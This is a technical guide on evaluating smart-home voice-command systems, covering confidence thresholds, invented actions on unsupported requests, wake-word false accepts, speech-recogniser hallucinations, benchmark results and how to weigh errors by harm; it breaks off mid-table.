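A threshold's *slack* is the difference between the true accuracy of the answers it accepts and the target. On English commands with a 95% target, 96.2% of Jev's accepted answers were right, so its threshold had 1.2 points of slack. Brom applied the thresholds chosen in English to the same commands in 51 other languages or regional variants. They still met the target in 8. Jev met the target wherever it lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy and missed it wherever it lost 1.2 or more.

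Jev's expected calibration error was 0.030 or less in every locale, so measuring calibration did not reveal the problem. The thresholds had filtered out less than 1% of the English commands. An integrator should check how much a threshold filters out before assuming that it will work elsewhere.

Choosing a new threshold in each language helps, but the system may then act on few commands. With Learn then Test, the released version of Laya met the 95% target in 35 of the 51 locales, where it typically acted on about 45 commands per 1,000.

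Ordinary typing mistakes had a similar effect. Brom chose thresholds on clean text and then added typos, swapped words, or removed capitals, punctuation and accents. Typos, alone or mixed with other changes, lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points, but its thresholds failed in 9 of 12 such conditions. In the worst condition, they missed the 95% target in 81% of trials. Thresholds for the fine-tuned Laya failed in 11 of the 12.

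A stricter threshold protects poorly against typos. A search for the most damaging single typo changed the fine-tuned Laya's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese commands, and most of those decisions had scored above 0.99. In one case, two typos turned a request to delete a list into a command to brighten the lights, with a score of 0.90. Ordinary users would trigger such errors less often than this deliberate search did. The remedy for ordinary mistakes is to leave them in the sample used to choose the threshold.

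Requests also change over time. In one simulation, Brom introduced topics that the model had not seen in training and checked accuracy after each period of 500 commands. With the original threshold and no retraining, 94% of the periods after the change fell below the 95% target. Retraining the model at regular intervals reduced this to 83%. Rerunning Learn then Test in each period reduced it to 37%, the best result of the methods tried, but needed labels for about 30% of the commands. After such a large change in topics, the integrator may need a better model.

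### Include requests the system can't fulfil

Brom's voice-assistant questions always included the right intent among the options, so the results don't measure how a system handles unsupported requests. A system could meet a 95% target on this test and still act on every request for a missing device.

To include unsupported requests, the tester runs each one with the same options the product will offer, including an explicit "none" option if the product has one, and records the highest score given to any real action. If that score reaches the threshold, the system would act, and any action is wrong because the request is unsupported.

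Unsupported requests can be pooled with supported ones, but then the result depends on the mix. It is safer to set two limits:

- *Accuracy on supported requests:* at least 95% of the actions the system takes are right.
- *Invented-action rate:* the system acts on at most 5% of unsupported requests.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to several risks at once. Here, a threshold is accepted only if it passes both tests. The second test calculates how likely it would be to see so few invented actions if the true rate were 5%.

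The development half of the 600-command sample described earlier has 120 supported requests and 115 unsupported ones. With this many supported requests, a threshold can pass the first test with at most one wrong action. To pass the second test, the system can act on at most one of the unsupported requests. The sample is just large enough to test these two limits and far too small to test a 99% target. With 500 accepted commands, the first test would allow 16 errors, so adding more supported requests is worthwhile, and they are the easiest kind to collect from logs.

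Angelopoulos and Bates limit false alarms in a toxic-comment filter with a less strict method, which can be adapted to invented actions. The tester sorts the 115 scores from lowest to highest and lets the system act only above the 111th, which leaves at most four invented actions in the sample. On average over many samples, no more than 5% of new unsupported requests will trigger an action. But the rate for a single sample could be higher, whereas Learn then Test limits the chance of that to 5%. For a lock, the stricter limit of one action in 115 seems right.

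The formula for precision in use then combines the two results. At a threshold of 0.90 in the hypothetical example, the system acts correctly on 48.4% of supported requests and wrongly on 1.6%. If 10% of real requests are unsupported and the invented-action rate is 5%, then 95.7% of all actions are correct. If the invented-action rate is 20% and the results on supported requests stay the same, precision falls to 92.7%.

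### Why 0.27 can be a sensible threshold

Trail, the home controller described earlier, applies its threshold of 0.27 to the product of three probabilities, so the threshold is less lenient than it looks next to one of 0.95. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 have a product of 0.27 and a geometric mean of 0.65.

Moving a threshold from one system to another can therefore make it useless. If a model chooses among three options, its top probability is always at least 0.33, so a threshold of 0.27 would never make it abstain. A threshold of 0.95 in Trail would require an average probability of about 0.98 across the three steps.

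A threshold of 0.27 is fairly permissive even for a product, because Trail passes over "none" (no device fits) even when it scores highest. Suppose the room and the operation each get 0.95, the best device gets 0.35 and "none" gets 0.60. The product is 0.32, so Trail acts on the device even though "none" scored higher. If the product were a calibrated probability, the cost rule would justify a threshold of 0.27 only when a wrong action was about 1.4 times as bad as a refusal. That ratio might be acceptable for a lamp, but it is too low for a front door.

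Masood and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.27 using validation requests. They also fitted a temperature to about 3,500 individual decisions and found that the scores needed no correction. But even if each decision's score is calibrated, the product of the three scores may not be, because the decisions can share a mistake. An integrator who wants to apply the cost rule should check the calibration of the product.

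Evaluators can compare systems with different thresholds by their coverage at the same selective risk and the same limit on invented actions.

### Setting, locking and rechecking a threshold

1. **Write down the limits.** Before looking at any scores, set the target accuracy and the maximum invented-action rate, with stricter limits for risky actions such as unlocking a door.
2. **Freeze the system.** Fix the model version, prompt, list of options and score formula. Fit any temperature on separate commands.
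3. **Choose the threshold on the development half.** Include unsupported requests, typing mistakes and every language the product will support. List the candidate thresholds first, then run Learn then Test with both limits. If none passes, collect more commands or have the system ask before acting.
4. **Lock it.** Record the threshold together with everything fixed in step 2, since the number means nothing without them.
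5. **Run the held-back half once.** Report coverage, selective risk and the invented-action rate, with confidence intervals. If the threshold misses a limit, choosing another one and testing it on the same commands would bring back the problem of luck. The next attempt needs new commands.
6. **Audit actions at random.** In use, have a person check a random sample of the actions the system takes by itself. Requests it handed over are harder than average, so they give a misleading picture of its accuracy. If one household makes 30 requests a day and the system acts on all of them, checking 5% would take nearly six weeks to collect 59 actions, the minimum for a 95% target. Integrators will usually need to combine data from many homes.
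7. **Repeat the test after any change.** This includes a new model version, a new language, new types of device or a reworded prompt. Jev's update from version 1.13 to 1.14 changed its decision on only 1.4% of Brom's Portuguese commands, but if most of those changes were for the worse, they could use up a slack of 1.2 points.

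## Testing spoken commands

The tests described so far begin with text. Before a spoken command reaches the command model, the device has to detect its wake word, determine that the speech is meant for it, and transcribe it. An error at any of these stages can cause an unwanted action or block a wanted one, even if the command model handles every typed request correctly.

### Counting wake-word errors

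A *false accept* is an activation when nobody said the wake word. A *false reject* is a missed wake word, and the *false reject rate* is the fraction of spoken wake words that the system misses. False accepts come from television, conversation and other background sound. This audio contains no wake words from which to calculate a similar rate, so testers report *false accepts per hour* of audio.

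Dividing false accepts by the number of commands would make the rate depend on how often people use the device. Four false accepts a week come to 2 per 100 commands in a household that gives 200 commands a week, and 20 per 100 in one that gives 20, although the device behaves identically in both. A percentage of the detector's decisions can look low even when false accepts are frequent. A detector that scores the audio every 0.1 seconds makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so an error rate of 0.01% could mean 3.6 false accepts an hour.

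One sound can push several neighbouring scores above the threshold, so the tester needs a rule for what counts as one event. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) counts a new event only after the score has dropped below the threshold and at least a second has passed since the last detection. A wake word counts as detected if an event begins after the word starts and no later than half a second after it ends. The paper measures false accepts on a separate stream with no wake words.

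A stricter threshold lowers false accepts and raises false rejects, so a fair comparison holds one of these rates fixed. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) sets every detector to 0.1 false accepts per hour and compares false reject rates. Its laboratory results also show that a false reject rate means little without a noise level. When the noise had ten times the power of the speech, the detector missed 26.7% of wake words from the unprocessed microphone signal and 0.1% after noise cancellation. When the noise had about 30 times the power, it missed 71.2% and 2.8%, respectively.

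To turn the hourly rate into something a household would recognise:

false accepts per week = false accepts per hour × hours of background speech per week

If a home has six hours of television and conversation a day, a rate of 0.1 false accepts per hour gives about four a week. The hours counted have to contain the same kind of audio as the test. Multiplying a rate measured on continuous speech by all 168 hours in a week would overstate the number of false accepts.

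The rule of three also works with hours in place of requests. If a device has no false accepts in 30 hours, its true rate is probably below 0.1 per hour. To show that this home would have fewer than one false accept a week, the device must run through 126 hours of background speech without any.

### Accidental activations in 2019 and 2020

Two studies from 2020 counted false accepts on commercial smart speakers. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television drama and comedy to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each device lit up, and the researchers discarded any activation where the subtitles contained the wake word.

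Their headline figure is up to 0.95 activations per hour, or 40 a week in the example home. This seems to be a peak rather than any device's average. The worst device in the American tests, a speaker running Microsoft's Cortana, had 54 distinct false accepts over two playings, or 0.2 to 0.4 per hour depending on how many occurred both times. Most false accepts recurred in less than a quarter of the repeat playings, so playing a recording once will miss many of them.

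*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 smart speakers with thirteen 24-hour samples of television, news and speech recordings. The table converts the paper's totals for five English wake words.

| Wake word | False accepts in 312 hours of audio | Per hour | Per week in the example home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 0.63 | 27 |
| Alexa | 100 | 0.32 | 13 |
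| Echo | 43 | 0.14 | 6 |
| OK/Hey Google | 23 | 0.07 | 3 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 0.03 | 1 |

These rates are a little high because the researchers played each sample twice and counted a false accept if it occurred in either playing. They also include every time a device lit up, whether or not it then acted. The major vendors ran a second wake-word check on their servers, which stopped all but 8 of Cortana's false accepts but let through about half for several other wake words. An integrator should log activations, uploads, transcripts and actions separately, since privacy depends on the uploads and unwanted actions depend on which false accepts pass every later stage.

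The choice of background audio also affects the measured false-accept rate. Typical false accepts were "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "OK, cool" for "OK Google", while six hours of noise without speech produced none. Six hours without a false accept would only put the rate below about 0.5 per hour, and a longer test with the same noise would still have missed the main cause, which is speech that sounds like the wake word. Such phrases vary by language. In German, for example, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") could set off "Amazon".

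These figures describe software that is more than six years old, so they are not a reliable guide to current speakers. The recent sources cover components rather than finished products. The 0.1 per hour in the noise study, for example, is a setting its developers chose for comparison, not a measurement of how often a speaker on sale today wakes by mistake. An integrator will have to ask the vendor for a current figure or measure it.

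### Is the speaker talking to the device?

Assistants that keep listening after a command, so that the user needn't repeat the wake word, have to distinguish follow-up commands from remarks to other people. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a small on-device detector for this. From sound alone, it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.83, so it missed about one in six remarks meant for the device. Its false-trigger rate was 2.1% in ordinary conditions and 7.8% with a television on. If that is a share of speech segments, and a television produces 300 segments an hour, 7.8% would mean about 23 false triggers an hour. The tester should therefore ask for both the percentage and the hourly rate.

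Developers often summarise such detectors with the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. Products rarely use that threshold, because one error is usually worse than the other. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025) therefore also plots the trade-off between the two errors across thresholds, separately for each way of starting a conversation.

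A filter can also catch false activations after transcription. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tested one only on cases that an existing system had got wrong, and reports that it cut the error rate from 100% to 45.7%, accepting 70.3% of the intended activations and stopping 39.9% of the unintended ones. Because the test set included none of the existing system's correct decisions, it can't be used to measure how many of them the filter would spoil. A rule that reversed every decision of the existing system would have had a 0% error rate on this set but would be useless in a home.

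### Words from silence

After a false activation, the recogniser may receive a recording with no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the usual measure, word error rate, doesn't suit such recordings, because it compares the output with a reference text that contains words. The simplest measure is the share of recordings without speech for which the recogniser outputs any text.

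Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open speech recogniser, often outputs words when there is no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2025) tested its large-v3 version on 301,317 files without speech, and the model produced words for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching", probably because the model was trained on video subtitles.

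About 1% of the outputs were "okay". A home assistant can safely ignore "thanks for watching", but if it has just asked whether to unlock the front door, an "okay" transcribed from silence could unlock it. A test of spoken confirmations should therefore include some trials in which nobody answers.

The rate depends heavily on the set-up. In a smaller test, Whisper produced words for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that the same model produced words for 61.9% of silent clips, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips of other sounds. Zolkepli used different recordings and let the model choose the language, while Barański and colleagues had fixed it to English. If a lone full stop counts as output, Zolkepli's rate is 100% for all three kinds of clip.

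One way to reduce invented text is to put a *voice activity detector*, which passes on only the parts of a recording that seem to contain speech, in front of Whisper. When Barański and colleagues did this on speech with added noise, the share of transcripts with detectable invented text fell from about 21% to 0.2%. Another remedy is to train the recogniser to write nothing when there is no speech, but this can make it miss real speech. One fine-tuned version in Zolkepli's tests wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for the original.

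This is the recogniser's version of over-abstention. Zolkepli addressed it by training Whisper on both speechless clips and recordings of the phrases it tends to produce when there is no speech, so that the same words were correct for some clips and wrong for others. His best version produced words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still produced words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without speech, down from 99.9%.

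Some newer models that take audio directly also seem better. On two silent clips in *MECAT* (2025), a test of audio understanding, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Flash correctly reported no speech, while Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported a man announcing that he was going to be a father. Two clips are only an illustration. The original Whisper is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads a month by Zolkepli's count, so an integrator should find out which recogniser a product contains.

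### A benchmark for rejecting speech

After transcribing speech, the assistant can still decide not to respond. *Reject or Not?* (Men, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Chinese benchmark for this decision, built from the logs of appliance maker Midea. The benchmark has 11,913 utterances in 12 categories. The assistant should accept five of them: wake words, supported commands, clear commands that Midea doesn't yet support, chat it can answer, and vague remarks that follow a valid command. It should reject abusive language, non-human sounds, garbled text, talk between people, unreasonable commands such as setting an air conditioner to 40 degrees, and two kinds of vague chat.

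"Accept" here means passing the utterance on for a reply. The benchmark therefore tests the decision whether to respond, and wrongly accepting an utterance does not necessarily lead to an action that nobody requested.

The researchers' own method uses a small language model, fine-tuned on equal numbers of utterances to accept and reject, to classify each utterance. The model's prompt includes the household's recent conversations and the three most similar utterances that the system had wrongly rejected in the past. The method scored 96.75%, the best of the systems compared. But a system that accepted everything would score 95.0%, because that share of the utterances belongs in the "accept" categories.

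The next table separates the two abilities. The percentages are approximate, worked out from the results for each category.

| System | Input | Rejected what it should | Accepted what it should | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | any | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Men and colleagues' method | text | 50% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5-Chat, general prompt | text | 67% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-5-Chat, "optimized" prompt | text | 47% | 92% | 90% |
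| Step-Audio 2 mini, general prompt | speech | 45% | 80% | 78% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, "optimized" prompt | speech | 3% | 99.8% | 95% |

The method rarely rejects a valid request, but it lets through half of the requests it should stop. For these two models, the optimized prompt hurt performance on the hard categories, although Men and colleagues write that it helped. It made the models accept more requests of every kind, and overall accuracy rose because nearly every request in the test deserved acceptance.

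The speech results need particular care because Men and colleagues made the recordings by having software read the text aloud. A "non-human sound" is therefore a synthetic voice reading a transcript, not a recording of a barking dog. The benchmark requires assistants to reject even lifelike synthetic speech, so they should reject the entire speech set. The text is much more useful because it comes from real users. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of 1.8 to 3.4 errors of this kind a day for leading assistants, but it names no survey, so an integrator shouldn't use that figure as a base rate.

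### Missing things and ambiguous requests in MIST

*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that take speech directly and control a simulated home. The benchmark has 10,000 conversations in synthetic voices with American, British and Australian accents, and includes hesitations and artificial noise. The model receives the home's layout and current state as text and the latest request as audio. It must then act, ask a question, or explain why it is doing nothing.

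The main measure is whether the home ends up in the right state. A baseline that never changed anything was right 71.6% of the time, because the correct response to many turns is a question or a refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. The five open models scored between 48.8% and 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.3%, all below the baseline. At least 46% of each open model's faulty calls were unwarranted actions.

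The replies varied even more. When a request was ambiguous, such as one for "the bedroom" in a home with two, Flash-Lite failed to ask for clarification 93.3% of the time, and Pro only 10.6%. Failing to ask is therefore a weakness of the smaller model, not of speech models in general.

Every Gemini model erred on over 70% of the cases where the right reply was that something could not be found. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that even leading models struggle to recognise a missing device. They may be right, but the label for these cases also covers missing routines, such as a schedule the user wants to delete, and the instructions for the model that judged the replies mention only routines. A model that asked "Which routine do you mean?" would also have failed, without taking any action. The 70% figure therefore shows that replies were often unhelpful, but it can't be used as the rate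 at which models invent actions for missing devices.

MIST also has no text-only condition, so when Flash-Lite acts on an ambiguous request, a tester can't tell whether it misheard the words or understood them and acted anyway. These models date from 2025, so they would also have to repeat the comparison on current models.

### How much does transcription cost?

*VOICEAGENTBENCH* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison for function calls. It tested the same language models on the same requests as correct text and as transcripts, in five Indian languages other than Hindi. Whisper produced one set of transcripts, and IndicConformer, a recogniser built for Indian languages, produced another. The table shows how often Gemma3 27B, an open language model, filled in a call's arguments correctly.

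| Input | One function given | Model chooses the function | Several calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 79.6% | 71.1% | 76.6% |
| IndicConformer transcript | 63.2% | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| Whisper transcript | 41.2% | 37.6% | 43.0% |

Whisper's errors lowered scores by 34 to 38 points, and changing only the recogniser recovered more than half of the loss in each column. Someone who had tested only the spoken version might have mistakenly replaced the language model instead of the recogniser.

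Transcription errors affected the arguments more than the choice of function. When Qwen3 8B had only one function available, it still called that function 97.9% of the time from Whisper's transcripts, but its score on the arguments dropped from 72.1% to 41.3%. In a home, the arguments are the room, the device and the temperature, so a transcription error can easily produce a valid command that gets one of them wrong.

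Averages across languages hide large differences in accuracy. With Whisper's transcripts and one function available, Gemma3 27B filled in the arguments correctly for 81.3% of Hindi requests, 35.1% of Malayalam ones and 7.6% of Telugu ones. Llama 3.3 70B got 58.5% on the same Telugu requests with the same recogniser. Poor transcripts therefore can't fully explain Gemma's low Telugu score, and an integrator has to test each recogniser together with the language model that will process its output.

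Models that take speech directly don't need a transcript, but they were not generally better than transcribing first. The strongest one, KimiAudio 7B, slightly beat Whisper with Qwen3 8B on the simplest English task, 75.8% to 72.3%, but fell behind it on average in the Indian languages. Jain and colleagues did not test background noise or closed commercial models. Every tool-calling request also had a correct call, so the results don't show whether bad transcripts cause more invented actions.

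### A test that separates the causes

An integrator can make the same comparison for the whole device by running one set of commands in four conditions. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Correct actions on supported requests | Invented-action rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 92% | 7% |
| Transcript of a close, quiet recording | 87% | 9% |
| Transcript of the same recording played across a noisy room | 74% | 14% |
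| Whole device in the same noisy room, with wake word | 69% | 11% |

The first row shows the command model alone. Adding the recogniser lowers the score by five points even in good conditions, and distance and noise lower it by another 13, so a better microphone or noise cancellation looks like the most promising fix. The last row adds wake-word detection and the check on whether the user is addressing the device. The invented-action rate falls from 14% to 11%, but probably only because the device sometimes didn't wake up. If the product uses a model that takes speech directly, the tester can give that model the text and then the recordings, and skip the transcripts.

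Testers should score each action against what the person said, even when the transcript differs. Suppose someone asks to switch on the "hall fan", which doesn't exist, and the recogniser writes "hall lamp", which does. Switching on the lamp is an invented action to the user, although the command model followed the transcript correctly. If the log includes the transcript, the tester can attribute the error to the recogniser.

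The minimal pairs described earlier suit speech well, because the same recording can be played in both test homes. For example, 20 people could each read 40 sentences that are possible in one home and impossible in the other, giving 800 recordings. Playing each one at two distances and two noise levels in both homes makes 6,400 trials. At 15 seconds each, they would take about 27 hours, and software can run them unattended. The speakers should be real people, since Men, Chen and Jain and their colleagues all used synthetic voices. A few live trials would also help, because people raise their voices in a noisy room, and playing a recording doesn't reproduce that change.

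Background audio should be tested in a separate run with no commands. The run should include plenty of speech in the household's languages, along with some silence and music to test the recogniser. Dubois and colleagues found that many false accepts on Amazon's speakers stopped recurring after a few months, possibly because the system had adapted to the audio. A retest should therefore use new recordings.

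Both error rates should then appear separately for each accent, distance and noise level. If 15 of the 20 speakers have a false reject rate of 4% and the other five have 24%, the average is 9%, which matches neither group. In a group of five, one unusual voice can change the rate substantially, so the bootstrap should resample whole speakers, and a group that does badly needs more speakers before anyone draws a conclusion about its accent. The results should also be separated by speech disorder. In a 2024 study of recordings from people with aphasia, a language impairment, Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, and more often for speakers who paused longer.

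## Judging whether the errors are tolerable in use

An invented-action rate of 7% meant about 1.5 invented actions a week for the example household with 30 requests a day. Whether people would tolerate that depends on what the actions were, how soon someone noticed them and how hard they were to undo. Questions also annoy people, and a product that prevents nearly every unwanted action by asking them can be slower to use than the wall switch.

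### What usability means

The international standard on usability, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), treats usability as an outcome of using a product and divides it into three parts. *Effectiveness* is how accurately and completely people achieve their goals. *Efficiency* is how much time, effort, money and materials they use to do so. *Satisfaction* is how they respond to the product. ISO confirmed in 2023 that this edition is still current.

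The 1998 edition's definition of usability, which Userfocus quotes, refers to "specified users", "specified goals" and "a specified context of use". A command model's usability therefore depends on who is using it, for what purpose and in what context. For example, if the kitchen light comes on when someone asks for the hall light, a sighted person may see the mistake at once, while a blind person may find out only if the device announces what it did.

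The three parts can conflict. Asking before every action makes a system more effective but less efficient, so the integrator needs a way to weigh effectiveness against efficiency.

### Weighing success against effort

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, derive the weights from users' own ratings. The method has four steps:

1. People carry out set tasks with the system and rate their satisfaction.
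2. The tester scores each dialogue for task success with the kappa coefficient, κ = (*A* − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*). Here *A* is the share of details, such as a departure city, that the system got right, and *E* is the share it would get right by chance.
3. The tester counts the costs of each dialogue, such as the number of utterances or corrections.
4. A linear regression finds the weights that best predict satisfaction from success and costs.

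The result is a formula for performance:

performance = *α* × *N*(κ) − Σ *wᵢ* × *N*(*cᵢ*)

The *cᵢ* are the costs, and *α* and the *wᵢ* are the weights. *N* converts each measure into standard deviations from its mean, so that seconds and utterances can be compared.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with two train-timetable systems. One confirms each detail with a yes/no question and needs 23 utterances for an enquiry. The other repeats the details it has recognised in its next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?") and needs 10. In made-up data for 16 users, the slower system has a higher average κ, 0.83 against 0.66, but a lower average satisfaction, 2.0 against 3.5. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and corrections a weight of 0.78, so the faster system scores higher overall. Because the data are invented, the example shows how the method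 works, not what users prefer.

The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* reports that PARADISE is still widely used as a baseline. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) cites experiments showing that PARADISE can predict ratings but can't distinguish between groups of users. Walker and colleagues themselves warn against applying one system's weights to another.

For a command interface, the regression could include unwanted actions, questions and repeated commands. But it works poorly for rare, serious errors, which need a separate limit. If one home in 200 has its front door unlocked by mistake during a trial, there is almost no data for estimating how much that matters.

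### Grouping actions by harm

| Wrong action | Can the user undo it? | Possible harm | When someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a lamp | Yes, with one command | Brief annoyance | At once, if anyone is in the room |
| Sending a message | Often not, once someone has read it | Embarrassment, a leaked secret | Perhaps when the recipient replies |
| Making a payment | Sometimes, with effort | Lost money and time | Perhaps on the next statement |
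| Unlocking the front door | The lock yes, a burglary no | Theft, injury | Perhaps when someone comes home |

An action that is easy to reverse can still do lasting harm, as the last row shows. Locking the door again takes a second, but that doesn't undo anything that happened while it was unlocked. The direction of an action also matters, since wrongly locking a door is usually less dangerous than wrongly unlocking it.

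A single error limit for all actions can hide frequent errors on the dangerous ones. Suppose a household gives 196 commands a week for lights and 14 for the front door, and the integrator accepts wrong actions on up to 2% of commands. A system that errs on 1.5% of the light commands and 9% of the door commands makes 4.2 errors a week, which is exactly 2%, but more than one of those errors involves the door.

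Testers should classify each error by what the system did. If someone asks for the hall light and the door unlocks, that is a door error. The limit for doors should therefore be a number of unwanted unlockings per home per year, from any cause, including background speech.

Strict limits are very hard to verify by testing. By the rule of three, showing that a home would have less than one unwanted unlocking a year takes three home-years of testing with no unwanted unlockings, or about two weeks in 80 homes. A limit of one per century would take 300 home-years. For locks and large payments, it makes more sense to enforce the limit through design, for example by requiring a PIN.

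### Act, announce, ask or decline

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. His example, LookOut, was an addition to Microsoft Outlook. It read the email the user had opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with the details filled in. If *p* is that probability, the expected value of acting is:

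*p* × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if not)

The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form, and the software picks the option with the highest value. Each formula is a straight line when plotted against *p*. The lines cross at two thresholds. The software does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. If the software can only act or ask, and asking carries a fixed penalty, this method becomes Chow's rule.

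A command interface can also act and announce what it did ("Heating set to 24 degrees"), which gives the user a chance to reverse it. Because the user has asked for something, the interface should tell them when it declines to act.

The next table lists invented penalties, with answering a question set at 1. The table is based on the assumption that every wrong proposed action came from an unsupported request, which should have been declined.

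| Response | Action is right | Wrong lamp | Wrong heating change | Wrong unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act silently | 0 | 1 | 10 | 500 |
| Act and announce | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decline | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2.5 for heating assumes that users catch five in six announced errors immediately, at a cost of 1 each, and miss the sixth, at a cost of 10. These costs make each response the cheapest over the following ranges of *p*:

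| Action | Decline | Ask | Act and announce | Act silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | below 0.25 | never | never | above 0.25 |
| Heating | below 0.33 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.67–0.97 | above 0.97 |
| Front door | below 0.33 | 0.33–0.997 | 0.997–0.999 | above 0.999 |

Asking about a lamp is never worthwhile here, because switching the wrong lamp is no more trouble than answering the question. For the front door, few systems have confidence scores reliable to the third decimal, so in practice the system should either ask or decline.

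These thresholds should change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to act is then worse.

Design can also make wrong guesses less harmful. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, and when the user ignored its question, it apologised and disappeared. A command interface can offer "undo" after every action that allows it. If it asks about a lock and gets no answer, it should leave the lock as it is.

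### Estimating the costs from data

An integrator can estimate how much harm each kind of error does from recorded use instead of guessing. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) did this for a system that books conference rooms in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*. Bohus (2007) gives the full account in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*. The data came from 449 sessions with 46 people, in which the system rejected any utterance with a confidence score below 0.3, whatever it had just asked.

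Bohus used a regression to predict whether a booking succeeded from the average number of details the system understood correctly and incorrectly per turn. He estimated the effects separately for three kinds of prompt, then found the threshold that gave the best balance for each. The effects below are changes in the log odds of success for each additional detail per turn.

| Prompt | Benefit of a correct detail | Cost of a wrong detail | Best threshold |
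|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Yes/no question | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Specific ("Starting at what time?") | 2.53 | 3.56 | 0.61 |

The fixed threshold was too strict for open prompts, where the system wrongly rejected 17.4% of utterances, and too lax for specific prompts. For yes/no questions, any threshold from 0 to 0.6 worked about equally well. Optimising for shorter bookings gave the same three thresholds.

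The data clearly support the finding that errors after specific prompts do a lot of harm, but the estimated harm from the other two kinds of error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bohus projected that the new thresholds would raise the success rate from 82.8% to 87.2%, but he didn't run the system with them. The method measures harm only through failed bookings, so an integrator who used it for a home would have to judge for themselves how harmful an unlocked door is.

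Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, estimated how many syllables each of four responses, much like those above, would add to a conversation. His system guided people through a virtual city, and he counted syllables because the total spoken best predicted satisfaction. Recovering a rejected detail took about 15 syllables on average, while misunderstanding someone's destination added about 262. By his formulas, the system should accept a destination without checking only if it is at least 96% sure, and should ask if it is between about 47% and 96% sure. For a minor detail, such as how many storeys a building has, asking is never worthwhile.

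When the system announced what it had heard by repeating a misheard detail in passing ("Ok, a red building, ..."), users failed to correct it 82% of the time. If users missed heating errors as often, the penalty for an announced error in the earlier example would be about 8.4 instead of 2.5, and announcing would never be the response with the lowest penalty. Skantze thinks the system's flat intonation and abrupt fragments may have confused people, so a clear sentence today would probably do better. An integrator should still measure how many announced errors users catch before treating announcements as a safeguard.

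### When people prefer false positives

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) found that users minded misses more than false positives. The researchers had expected the reverse, which designers often assume. Their assistant highlighted meeting requests in emails, and clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. Each participant dealt with 20 emails using one of two versions. Both versions were right on 10 emails, but one made 8 false positives and 2 misses, and the other made 2 false positives and 8 misses.

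Kocielnik and colleagues had 325 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks. Those whose version made more false positives estimated its accuracy at 71% on average, compared with 58% among those who had the other version. They also rated it more acceptable, at 5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale.

Ease of correction is the likely reason. A user can ignore a false highlight, but after a miss they have to enter the date and time by hand. Kocielnik and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since they didn't vary the effort of correction. It fits well with weighing errors by their consequences, but it also limits how far the result applies to command interfaces. A highlight does nothing until someone clicks it, so it is closer to a question than to an action. The study supports offering suggestions freely, and possibly acting freely on lamp commands, but it doesn't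 justify accepting more unwanted payments.

Both versions were 50% accurate, but users of both overestimated their accuracy, so satisfaction surveys can't replace the log for measuring errors.

There is little evidence on how people react to errors by current assistants. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared 50 people's stated preferences for help with drafting emails to 750 choices they made between pairs of options. Their stated preferences were a poor guide to their choices. The study covers when to offer help, not wrong actions, but it is a reason to set error limits after people have used a product, or at least to revisit them then.

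### A live trial in one home

Kasnesis and colleagues came closest to judging effectiveness as a user would. In the live trial described earlier, a rater checked the effects and the reply for the same 46 requests in each of three set-ups.

| | Hosted models throughout | Hosted for planning and code only | Local models throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | 25/26 | 24/26 | 24/26 |
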